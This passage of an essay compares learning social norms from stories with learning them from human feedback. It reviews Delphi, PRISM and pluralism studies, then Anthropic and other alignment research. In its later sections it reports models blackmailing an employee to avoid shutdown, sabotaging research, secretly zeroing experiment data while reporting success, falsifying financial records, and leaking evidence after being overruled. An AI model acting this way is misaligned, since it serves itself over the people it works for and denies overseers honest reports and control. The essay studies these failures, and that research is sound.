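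Jokes and slips have the same effect as randomly mislabelled characters. If a share p of raters really prefer queueing and a fraction e of all choices come out reversed, the observed share is

e + p(1 − 2e)

In the earlier example, a reward difference of 2 meant that 88 percent of people would choose queueing. If 10 percent of choices are reversed, only about 80 percent of the recorded choices favour queueing, and a reward model trained on them without correction would learn a difference of about 1.4. Developers can correct for this if they can estimate the error rate, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for random answers in their model.

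A shared preference for what sounds good is more like the heist film, because it leads many raters to make the same mistake, such as favouring sycophantic answers. Collecting more choices from the same people would make the reward model more certain that confident explanations are better, whether or not they are correct.

A recorded choice also contains fewer cues than a story. A reader can notice that a story's praise for a queue-jumper doesn't fit the facts, but a click made as a joke looks the same as a serious one. Asking raters to explain their choices would provide some of those cues, but it would take more of their time, and a person or model would have to interpret the explanations.

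## Whose norms are learned

Even clear evidence of approval shows only what particular people approve of. Suppose customers in one town let an elderly person go to the front of the pharmacy queue, while customers in another town expect everyone to wait their turn. A robot that learned its norms in the first town will annoy people in the second, whether it learned them from stories or from ratings. Whoever picks the stories or hires the raters therefore decides much of what the robot learns.

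### Choosing the stories

*Goofus & Gallant* has appeared since 1940, and the behaviour it presents as proper has changed greatly since then. Frazier and colleagues used only strips from 1995 to 2017. That makes sense if the aim is to teach current American manners, but the judgment that the manners of 1995 are better than those of 1940 came from the researchers, not the comic.

The researchers made a bigger cut to *Plotto*, the 1928 plot manual. They removed the overtly racist and misogynistic plots, along with any others they judged unsuitable on those grounds, which reduced the collection by 38 percent, from 1,462 plots to 900. They needed a norm against misogyny to recognise a plot as misogynistic, and they could hardly have learned it from a book that offered such plots to writers. The remaining collection therefore reflects the researchers' values as well as the author's. Few people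 today would object to the cut, but a team working in 1928 would probably have removed different plots or none.

Frazier and colleagues used *Plotto* to test their classifier, so removing these plots also meant they could not tell whether the classifier would recognise racist conduct as wrong. They could have kept the plots and had workers label them as violations, but the workers would then have had to read them. Workers in the United States labelled the plots that remained, and only 38 percent of the original book reached the final test.

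Riedl worried that leaving out antiheroes would give a false picture of a society. Leaving out its prejudices does the same, because the shortened *Plotto* makes the fiction of 1928 look more tolerant than it was. The full book would suit a historian but not a designer teaching a robot how to behave, and we can't use the stories to decide which purpose matters.

### Norms from Reddit

Norm datasets replace the author's judgment with the judgments of many people, but those people can still be similar to one another. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) examines the datasets behind Delphi, a model that answers questions about everyday conduct. All of them took at least some of their situations from Reddit. Where the datasets' creators reported who the annotators were, most identified as white and American. An earlier version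 of the paper, *A Word on Machine Ethics*, also notes that Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the general population.

Combining several datasets did little to widen the range of norms in Delphi's training collection. About 1.5 million of its 1.7 million judgments came from *Social Chemistry 101*, which covers only the norms of English-speaking North America.

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi correctly labeled greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it also labeled eating with the left hand as normal in India and Sri Lanka, where people consider it unclean and offensive. An American annotator would have had little reason to think of that rule.

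### The dispute over Delphi

Talat and colleagues' main objection would apply even if the annotators were more varied. Delphi's creators called it a descriptive model, one that reports what people think is right. Talat and colleagues reply that giving a verdict such as "it's wrong" amounts to telling someone what to do, so Delphi prescribes norms and treats the average opinion of its annotators as correct.

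Talat and colleagues illustrate the problem of learning norms from many people's judgments with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close to the true weight, which anyone could check by weighing the animal. Moral judgments can't be checked this way. For instance, most people in some parts of Europe are prejudiced against Roma people, and a model trained on judgments collected there could learn that prejudice. Talat and colleagues argue that societies correct such views through debate, and that people have no way to argue with a model that issues verdicts.

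They also point out that Delphi mixes different kinds of judgment. It answered "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee if you are Mormon, which is a religious rule, and to drinking coffee if you are pregnant, which is medical advice.

Jiang and colleagues write in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2025) that Delphi predicts the judgments of its American participants, whom they describe as mainly educated and white. The researchers say they do not necessarily endorse those judgments. They see an advantage in learning from many people's verdicts on simple cases, because researchers then rely less on their own values than if they wrote the rules themselves. They trace the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for common patterns in people's moral judgments. Rawls later argued that principles of justice should also correct those patterns, and Jiang and colleagues agree that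 Delphi needs such correction.

To measure Delphi's biases, researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, producing 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3 percent of the statements overall, but about 6 percent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers reworded the statements to say that people *should* have each right, the overall figure fell to 0.2 percent. Some of the contradictions may therefore have arisen because poor people often lack these rights in practice.

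Jiang and colleagues then collected new judgments on questions that visitors had asked Delphi, many of them about race, gender and other identities. Adding these to the training data reduced the error on the original statements to 0.7 percent. But the researchers had to choose which topics needed more data and which declaration to treat as correct. Like the cuts to *Plotto*, these choices brought in values from outside the collection.

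Their reply works for Delphi as a survey of American opinion, but less well when Delphi guides an agent, as it did in the text games played by GALAD. The agent avoids whatever Delphi predicts its annotators would condemn, so it applies those annotators' norms to everyone it meets.

### Whose opinions a trained model matches

Developers who use human feedback hire the people who give it, so they could choose a broad sample, but early developers did not. For example, almost none of the contractors who judged answers for InstructGPT were 65 or older.

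Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, looked for traces of such choices in the finished models. They gave nine language models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls and compared the answers with those of 60 groups in the US population. For each question, they numbered the N possible answers in order and calculated the distance W between the model's distribution of answers and the group's. This is the smallest average number of steps by which answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The score for the match is the average over all questions of

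1 − W / (N − 1)

Suppose a question has four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone in a group picks the first. A model that always picks the second answer scores 0.67, and a model that always picks the last scores 0.

These are some of the scores for two OpenAI models. The first had learned only from text, and the second had also been trained with human feedback:

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
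|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The model trained only on text was closer to poorer people than to richer ones, and about equally close to liberals and the very conservative. The model trained with feedback was closer to liberals and to richer people, but it was further from every group in the table than the text-only model was. One reason is that it usually gave a single answer more than 99 percent of the probability, whereas people in every group disagree with one another. For example, it expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99 percent of the time, more uniformly than any real group of liberals.

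Santurkar and colleagues note that the shift towards liberal and educated opinion fits what OpenAI had reported about its contractors, who were mostly young and college-educated. They do not claim that the contractors caused it, because OpenAI had not published the data or described the workers behind its commercial models. A model from AI21 Labs showed no such shift after training with feedback. The effect therefore seems to depend on how a developer collects and uses the feedback.

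Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group usually improved its match with that group, but only modestly, and the model still matched some groups better than others. All of these models are several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

### What changes when the raters change

A more direct test is to keep the models the same and change the raters. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) made this possible in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* by recording who gave each rating. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, and the instructions encouraged them to discuss their values or something controversial. At the start of each conversation, they rated answers from up to four models.

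The models' ranking depended on where the raters came from. One model fell seven places when only ratings from Asia counted, and another rose seven when only ratings from Africa counted. Some of these shifts may have been chance, because even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated giving a small group the power to choose one model for everybody. They drew a sample of people, found the model with the highest average rating in that sample, and calculated how much the whole population liked it. When only men chose, people who were not men tended to get a model they liked less.

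The result for race was more surprising. A sample of 100 white Americans tended to pick models that the US population as a whole liked slightly better than the models a representative sample of 100 picked. But people who were not white liked the white sample's models less than the representative sample's. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the all-white sample.

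No choice of raters would have pleased everybody. In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45 percent chance of being a given person's favourite when shown alongside three others.

### One reward for two groups

The two towns show what happens when a single reward model learns from people who disagree. Suppose 70 percent of the raters come from the first town and value letting the elderly customer go ahead at 2 points more than keeping one's place. The other 30 percent come from the second town and value keeping one's place at 2 points more. According to the noisy-choice formula, the share of all choices that favour giving way is

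0.7 × 0.881 + 0.3 × 0.119 = 0.652

A reward model fitted to these choices learns a difference of log(0.652 / 0.348), or about 0.63 points, in favour of giving way. Nobody in either town has that preference. A population in which everybody mildly prefers giving way could have made the same choices, and the fitted model would be the same.

A robot that maximises only this reward will always give way, in both towns. If it is also penalised for drifting from a starting policy that gives way half the time, it will give way 65 percent of the time when the penalty weight τ is 1, and 93 percent when τ is 0.25.

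The minority cannot reverse the result by caring more. Suppose people in the second town value keeping one's place 6 points above giving way, instead of 2. The average reward would now favour keeping one's place, because 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.4. But at 2 points these people already chose it 88 percent of the time, and their choices can only rise to almost 100 percent, so the fitted reward still favours giving way by about 0.48.

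Plot graphs have the same tendency, because even a modest majority of storytellers can turn their order of events into a rule.

One solution is to train a separate reward model for each town, if the robot knows where it is. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) applies this idea to countries. It uses PRISM ratings from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, and checks whether each country's reward model ranks answers to survey questions in the same order as that country's public. But PRISM recruited only English speakers, so its raters from Chile and Mexico may not be typical of their countries. A reward model for a whole country will also follow that country's majority.

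### Disagreement within countries

How much people disagree within a country therefore matters. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and picked the best of four answers to each. The researchers had written or selected some of the answers to express different values. For example, someone struggling with a loss might want an answer that draws on their faith or one that does not mention religion.

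The analysis used two scales that political scientists had developed from worldwide surveys. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from valuing economic and physical security to valuing personal autonomy. In all five countries, people's scores clustered around the middle, but many fell clearly on each side of both scales.

Language models were much less varied than people. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, almost all their scores fell on the secular and autonomy-minded side. Only 41 percent of people's scores lay within the region the models covered. The bias was smaller in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models' scores moved towards traditional values in Hindi.

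This affects feedback because raters usually choose among answers that a model has written. Suppose people from the first town watch two videos, and in both the robot keeps its place while an elderly customer waits behind it. They can say which robot stood more politely, but not that it should have given way. Recruiting raters from more countries will not help if none of the options matches what they want. Zhang and colleagues found that only 15 percent of four-answer sets generated in the usual way contained a traditional answer, and 30 percent contained a security-minded one.

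These figures rose to 60 and 53 percent when the researchers asked one model to write four answers that represented diverse values, instead of generating four answers independently. They then trained models on choices between such answers, using each of the four value orientations in turn. The trained models expressed the chosen values better than the original model in roughly 70 to 90 percent of comparisons, whereas training on ordinary sets of answers left the figure close to 50 percent. GPT-4o both made the training choices and judged the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn these preferences when the options differ, but not that people would be satisfied with the outcome.

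The team used the new method to build Community Alignment, a collection of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For more than 2,500 requests, at least ten people judged the same answers, so a developer can see how people's opinions differ.

### Substituting another culture's stories

Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier learned American norms, and suggest retraining it on labelled stories from another culture. Retraining should be easy. The classifier needed only about 700 labelled sentences, and experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that much larger models can learn values they rarely express by default.

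Finding the stories is harder. *Goofus & Gallant* is unusual because every act is labeled good or bad by which character does it, and another culture may have no equivalent. Translating the comic into Hindi would not be enough, because it would still teach American manners and would probably never mention eating with the left hand. Someone would have to find or commission Indian stories and ask Indian readers to label the acts in them. Frazier and colleagues did not try this with any culture.

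Work in other languages provides some indirect evidence. The experiments on children's honesty suggest that a Chinese story can promote honesty in China as the George Washington story did in Canada, though honesty is a norm that both countries share. JETHICS shows that researchers can build a large norm dataset in Japanese. But its annotators often disagreed, so replacing American judgments with Japanese ones still leaves open which Japanese people to follow.

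The same problem would arise with an Indian comic. An editor in one region would decide what its equivalent of Gallant does, and readers of another religion or caste might disagree. Using a different comic changes whose norms the machine learns, but someone still has to choose the comic.

### Religious traditions

Religious texts might seem to avoid this problem, because many people already accept them as moral guides and they contain many stories with explicit lessons. Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026), an Associated Press report from October, describes AI companies' growing interest in consulting religious traditions. Speaking at the Vatican about how AI should behave, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah said, "These are not questions a lab can answer." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted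 average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view".

Critics quoted in the report reply that traditions often contradict one another. An average could then describe a morality that nobody holds, which is the same defect as the 0.63 points in the two-town example. It would also lose information about whom a rule applies to. Most people see nothing wrong with coffee, so an average would approve of it for everyone, including Mormons who follow their church's rule against it.

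Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, raises a different objection. Keane argues that treating religion as a rule book suits scriptural religions, in practice mostly the Abrahamic ones, such as Judaism, Christianity and Islam. A company that extracts principles from religious traditions could favour these and distort faiths that do not see themselves mainly as systems of ethics. A machine that learns from text would add to the problem, because it would learn little from a tradition passed on mainly through ritual and daily life.

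Talking to believers could correct some of this, since they can explain how a community uses its texts. Anthropic said in May 2026 that it had met scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame who attended one meeting, was impressed by how seriously the company engaged with religion. But the company did not list the traditions it had consulted, so outsiders cannot tell which ones it left out. According to Fortune, the company hopes to include more traditions.

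### Past authors and present raters

An archive of stories preserves the norms of the people who wrote them. A learner can draw on many more generations than anyone could interview, but the archive also includes views that later generations rejected. Talat and colleagues mention the defence of slavery in the nineteenth-century United States. Someone today has to decide which older norms to keep, as Frazier and colleagues did with *Plotto*.

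Raters express the norms of people available when the ratings are collected, usually people who are online, speak the right language and will work for the pay offered. The PRISM participants gave all their ratings between November 22 and December 22, 2023. Stored ratings become dated, as stories do, and *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization* was still using the PRISM ratings in June 2026.

Raters, unlike the author of *Plotto*, can be asked again. PRISM participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so a new round with 1,500 people would cost about £16,000 in pay.

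## Which approach generalizes better

A robot will eventually meet situations that neither the stories nor the human feedback covered. Situations unlike those in the training data are called out-of-distribution, and a method generalizes well if the system still behaves acceptably in them. Both approaches have known failures of this kind. The *Goofus & Gallant* classifier was much less reliable on science fiction than on the comic, and a policy trained extensively to maximize a reward model's score can learn behaviour that the model scores too highly. These failures don't show which approach generalizes better, because they come from different systems doing different tasks.

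### A fair test

Suppose a designer wants to know whether stories or human feedback better prepares a robot to look after an elderly man's bank account, when its training covers only errands. She could make four copies of the same model and train one on stories about errands, one on people's comparisons of its own errands, one on both, and one on neither. Judges who didn't know which copy was which would then assess how each one handled the money.

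The story copy and the feedback copy should have equal budgets, but it is not obvious how to measure them. At the prices of the early experiments, $36 bought either 60 short stories or about 5,000 comparisons of short clips. The stories contain far more information, since each comparison records only a choice between two options. Matching the cost makes sense if the designer pays people for both. If a language model writes the stories, they cost very little, and the developer might match the amount of training instead.

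The answer could also depend on how she scores the copies. Suppose one behaves well on 95 percent of errands and 80 percent of banking tasks, while another does so on 80 percent of errands and 75 percent of banking tasks. The second drops by only 5 points, compared with 15 for the first, but the first still behaves better on banking tasks, and most people would rather trust it with the account.

No published study appears to have tested stories against new human comparisons in this way. The closest is probably Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026). They trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter model to show compassion for animals. One copy was trained on about 3,000 machine-written documents, mostly in the style of institutional reports. These documents presented concern for animals as part of competent decision-making and contained no instructions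 to care. Another copy was trained on questions and compassionate answers with similar content. On 26 questions about situations absent from the training data, the first copy scored 77 percent and the second 40 percent.

The comparison was unequal because the first copy learned from 5.12 million tokens and the second from about 0.19 million, partly because training on conversations usually counts only the assistant's replies. The same language model also wrote the documents and graded the answers, so the grades may have favoured its own phrasing. The documents' advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. Neither copy received the training that the fair test requires, since the first learned from reports rather than stories and the second imitated written answers instead of learning from people's choices.

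### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) provides more detailed evidence from Anthropic's work on its Claude models. It used honeypot evaluations, which give a model a tempting chance to misbehave and measure how often it does. In one fictional scenario, the model is an agent with access to a company's email. It learns that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. It could try to save itself by blackmailing him, and Claude 4 models sometimes did.

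Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. Anthropic's training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, bad habits might have spread from training on other tasks, or safety training might have left a gap. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. The vast majority of the safety data for Claude 4 was RLHF data from ordinary chat without tools. That had been enough when models mostly chatted, but it did not prepare models to act on what they found in someone's inbox. A robot could have the same problem if raters had judged how it talked about pharmacies but had never watched how it behaved in one.

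On this account, a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what its pretraining text suggests an AI would do. This fits an experiment in which researchers varied the AI's name in another honeypot, which gives the model a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly less often under the name Claude than under other names picked at random, although its rate was still quite high. The name should make no difference to a model that has learned a general rule against sabotage, but it could matter a lot if safety training had mainly shaped a character called Claude and the model played some other AI under other names.

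Reinforcement learning could narrow the gap without stories. Kutasov and colleagues took training conversations in which users made harmful requests, and added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions without changing the requests. The tools were useless for the requests, and the model never had to act on its own, but mixing in these conversations still made honeypot scores improve slightly faster during training.

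### Ten thousand good examples

Kutasov and colleagues tried to reduce misconduct by training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behaviour in situations similar to the tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI rejected the unethical option, and trained Sonnet 4 to imitate them. The average rate of misconduct fell from 22 to only 15 percent across three honeypots, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

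Choosing the examples with the preference model that Anthropic used as its reward model for RLHF gave a worse result. Kutasov and colleagues believe this model was poor at evaluating how an agent should behave in such dilemmas. This is some evidence that a reward model can fail to generalize from chat to agents. It is weak evidence about human feedback as a whole, because the preference model only selected examples and nobody collected new human judgments of agents in these dilemmas.

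The researchers then gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote the example responses, such as to think carefully about its role, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training, so the trained model saw only the responses. In a typical response written without the instructions, the AI compares the safety of fishing vessels with the cost of delays and rejects sabotage in a sentence or two. In a response written with them, an AI tempted to falsify performance data explains why that would be dishonest, then plans to object openly through the proper channels. After training on the best set of these examples, the rate of misconduct was about 3 percent.

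| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None of these examples | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | about 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting them for admirable reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, in a larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about the same as the larger set |

The number of examples does not explain the difference, because a similar difference appeared when every set had 8,000 transcripts. A more likely explanation is that good behaviour without stated reasons fits too many rules. A robot that queues for the medicine might be following a rule to respect other customers, or a rule to queue whenever it is on camera. If it also explains that the people ahead have waited longer, the camera rule fits less well. The same ambiguity meant that the penalty for theft could be anywhere between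 8 and 8,000.

However, the extra instructions may have changed the AI's actions as well as its reasons, so some of the improvement could have come from better actions. For example, an AI told to be transparent might also report the temptation to its managers, while one without that instruction just keeps working. Kutasov and colleagues also say they have seen similar effects from using the same scenarios in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards, so written reasons are not the only way to produce the improvement.

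### Advice about someone else's dilemma

The last row of the table is the most surprising. In this dataset, a user asks the AI for advice about a dilemma, often one in which breaking a rule or avoiding oversight would help with a reasonable goal. The AI gives a thoughtful answer but faces no temptation of its own.

In one example, a security expert at a power grid faces cyberattacks that move faster than people can approve a response. A rule requires human approval for any defence that could affect more than 10 percent of the network, because an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. The expert asks how far to raise the limit. Claude declines to pick a number, asks what caused the earlier blackout, and suggests automating only defences that are easy to reverse.

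Three million tokens of such conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of honeypot examples. (The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* puts the resulting rate of misconduct at zero, but the paper's later figures imply about 1 percent.) The quality of the answers was crucial. Claude drafted each one, then rewrote it with the relevant part of its constitution at hand. Without the rewriting, the rate of misconduct was 19 percent, hardly better than with no training.

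Training on advice also improved behaviour more broadly. Among the experimental models that Kutasov and colleagues compared, the one trained on advice did best on the overall measure of misconduct in an automated assessment. Improvements from training on scenarios close to the test may not generalize. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on the honeypot scenarios, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on the honeypot scenarios.

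These conversations most resemble an advice column, and are neither fiction nor human feedback. Social Chemistry 101 took some of its situations from an advice column, but people supplied its verdicts, whereas Claude wrote both the questions and the answers in these conversations.

### Stories written from a constitution

Kutasov and colleagues tested stories with synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on machine-written documents that resemble a model's original training text. They gave a pretrained model Claude's constitution and had it write stories about an AI that follows the constitution. The stories were clearly fictional and did not target blackmail or the other honeypots. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories significantly reduced misconduct.

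Larger collections combined stories with documents about the constitution, such as invented blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. The best-performing mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The researchers also compared training with and without about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens. Adding the stories reduced misconduct rates by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test.

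Many of these stories just show an AI getting through a difficult conversation. The narration describes how it sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm, which a transcript of its behaviour could not show. As Riedl pointed out, stories can state what a character is thinking. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether the psychological detail matters, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would be enough.

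Models also learned the constitution better from documents than from chats. When the researchers rewrote each document as a user's question and an assistant's answer, the trained models recalled the constitution less accurately and made up more. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The trained models also did not fully adopt what they could recite. They gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and a similar gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

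To see whether the benefits would last, Kutasov and colleagues trained three of four versions of a smaller Claude model on the constitution documents, then put all four through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions trained on the documents started out better and stayed better. OpenAI had found that most of the benefit of a different set of documents disappeared in realistic tests after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. During that training, its models' behaviour improved on every chat test except blackmail, regardless of which documents they had been trained on. The two results are compatible because Anthropic's reinforcement learning encouraged the same behaviour as its documents, while OpenAI's was unrelated to the subject of its documents. Anthropic's result therefore does not show that the effect of stories would survive long training on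 unrelated tasks.

### The same examples with different lessons

A related experiment shows how documents can affect what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on the same conversations, in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Beforehand, one copy had read documents explaining these preferences by a belief that good things should be affordable. The other had read documents that explained them by a fondness for American culture. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. (This is Chloe Li, not the Li who built Scheherazade.)

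They also tried the method on agents that discover they may be replaced. The models first learned from documents discussing a specification that explains, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. They then learned from ordinary conversations that followed the specification. With both stages, misconduct fell from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Training without the documents, on conversations that included written reasoning, left the rates at 48 and 14 percent. Training on the documents alone also left misconduct much higher than the two stages combined.

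Frazier and colleagues hoped that a prior learned from stories would reduce the need for teaching, and Li and colleagues measured a similar effect. They varied the number of example conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. Models trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to reach the same rate of misconduct as models that weren't. But with enough examples that included written reasoning, one model did about as well without the documents, and its misconduct rate approached zero either way. The examples were machine-written conversations to imitate, so the reduction might be different for human comparisons.

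Li and colleagues compared three specifications with the same five rules, using equal amounts of training text. One stated only the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and the third broke them down into many detailed sub-rules. Both longer versions led to better behaviour than the bare rules. Explanations worked better than sub-rules against one failure, in which a model reinterprets a rule to justify doing harm. In one model, explanations cut the rate of this failure from 20 to 2 percent, while sub-rules cut it to 12 percent.

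### Chosen norms and discovered norms

All of this supports training on good text, but much less of it supports learning values from stories as Riedl proposed. Anthropic's stories were written by a model with access to the constitution, so they contained norms the company had already chosen and written down, whereas Riedl wanted a machine to discover norms in the stories a culture had already produced. A developer with no constitution could not have followed Anthropic's method, and a norm missing from the constitution would appear in the stories only by accident. None of these experiments extracts an explicit reward function from a story.

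The figures are also hard to compare. The fall from 22 to 3 percent is an average over three honeypots for Claude Sonnet 4, while the fall from 65 to 19 percent is for blackmail alone and starts from a different point in training. The final rates therefore do not show that examples with admirable reasons work better than documents and stories by 16 points. The largest collections mixed stories with other documents, so only the comparison with and without the 12,000 stories isolates the effect of adding fiction. That comparison had no control in which 30 million tokens of other text replaced the 30 million tokens of stories.

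Most importantly for this question, no group of models received an equal number of new human comparisons. If people had watched Claude handling email and marked down the blackmail, they might have fixed the problem at least as efficiently as the advice did. Kutasov and colleagues were trying to repair a model, not to compare methods, and they say their techniques do not replace good reinforcement learning.

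The work also drew criticism on an online forum, mainly over Anthropic's announcement, which blamed the blackmail on internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. One critic objected that the experiments do not show this, because good stories can improve a model even if bad stories never harmed it. The critic added that the model could have learned blackmail from a story about an angry employee about to lose his job, rather than from text about AI. The critic also noted that advice to users had worked better than stories, and doubted that a good character would restrain a superhuman AI, since power is useful for almost any goal.

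Others replied that a problem's cause and its best cure can be different. They argued that the story experiments make Anthropic's explanation plausible by showing that a model's expectations from pretraining still affect its behaviour after further training. One added that the contrived plot probably mattered too, because details like the affair make little sense unless the AI uses them.

The critic accepted that pretraining text affects behaviour and mostly disputed the narrower claim that stories of evil AIs were to blame. The critic is right about the evidence for that claim. Kutasov and colleagues did not test it by removing such stories from Claude's pretraining text. Tice and colleagues filtered discussion of AI out of a small model's pretraining text, and the model made bad choices less often, but it was far weaker than Claude and the test was multiple-choice.

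### The evidence for feedback

The best evidence that learning from human feedback (RLHF) generalizes well comes from comparing it with imitation, which means training a model on example answers. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Robert Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and then tested it on news articles. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to one written by a person. RLHF beat imitation on both Reddit posts and news, but the two methods' scores fell by about the same amount on news, so RLHF did better there largely because it had started out ahead.

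On the easier test of a second task, following instructions, the two methods again lost about the same amount of performance. On the harder test, where each request contained several steps that often built on one another, RLHF lost much less. Kirk and colleagues call the results mixed once they allow for how well each method did on familiar material. RLHF also had more training data, because it started from the imitation model and then added human comparisons, about 64,000 in the summarising task.

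Human feedback also had a drawback in the summarising task, where RLHF made a model's answers to the same prompt much more alike. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting policy made the summaries worse and reduced variety further, although one might expect it to restore some.

A later comparison suggests that the choice of training data often matters more than the feedback method. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested imitation and five ways of learning from preferences. One model trained only to imitate Reddit summaries won 36 percent of comparisons with human-written summaries when tested on news. Reinforcement learning on Reddit preferences raised that to 59 percent, but another preference method did no better than imitation. Imitating news summaries written by a larger model gave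 the best result, 83 percent, but this kind of training also made the summaries much less varied.

Imitation did far worse in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, where Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) changed the rules of two tasks after training. In one, a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, so a jack, a queen and two twos could make 10 + 10 + 2 + 2. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13. Adding the same four cards would then give 27, so the model would need a different solution, such as 11 + 12 + 2 ÷ 2. In the other task, a model that had learned to navigate with directions such as "north" had to use "left" and "right" instead.

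| Success under the new rules | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, with pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation steps, in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation steps, with pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Imitation made the models worse than before, while reinforcement learning made them somewhat better. The prompt stated the new rules each time, so the models trained by imitation evidently kept doing what they had learned earlier. But the rewards came from a program that checked the answers, not from people. A program can check whether four cards make 24, but not whether a robot should have let an elderly customer go first. The result shows what reinforcement learning can do when the reward is correct, and human feedback only estimates the correct reward.

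Imitation is also useful. Chu and colleagues had to start with it so that the model would learn to answer in a format that reinforcement learning could build on. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that imitating a stronger model's answers can sometimes match or beat reinforcement learning.

As in these studies, copying examples of good behaviour achieved little in Anthropic's honeypot experiments, which used 10,000 of them. In each case, a model that copies answers can learn a habit that works only in familiar conditions. Reasons and rewards may both help because they give the model evidence about the purpose of the answers. However, a poor result for imitation is not necessarily evidence that feedback works better than stories. Stories about a character's decisions can convey reasons that plain example answers leave out, and Kirk, Chu and their colleagues did not test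 such stories.

### Misconduct that continued

Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which had a misconduct rate of zero on the company's existing honeypots. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, which Anthropic published in July, shows that newer tests could still expose failures. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched simulated workplaces for misconduct by models from several companies, running most scenarios 20 times with each model.

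In one scenario, a research agent has objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself, and the project's leader has overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. In one run it replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported that everything had gone well. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered in 13 runs and Opus 4.7 in 2, but no Claude model hid its interference.

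In another scenario, the agent works on the laptop of a company founder who wants to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered records to help him in all 20 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 13, Opus 4.6 in 8 and the newer Opus 4.8 in 1. In a third scenario, Opus 4.5 believed that its company was publishing a misleading safety result. Managers told it to drop the matter, and its email to outside auditors failed. So it gave the evidence to a frightened employee and helped her word a post to researchers at other companies.

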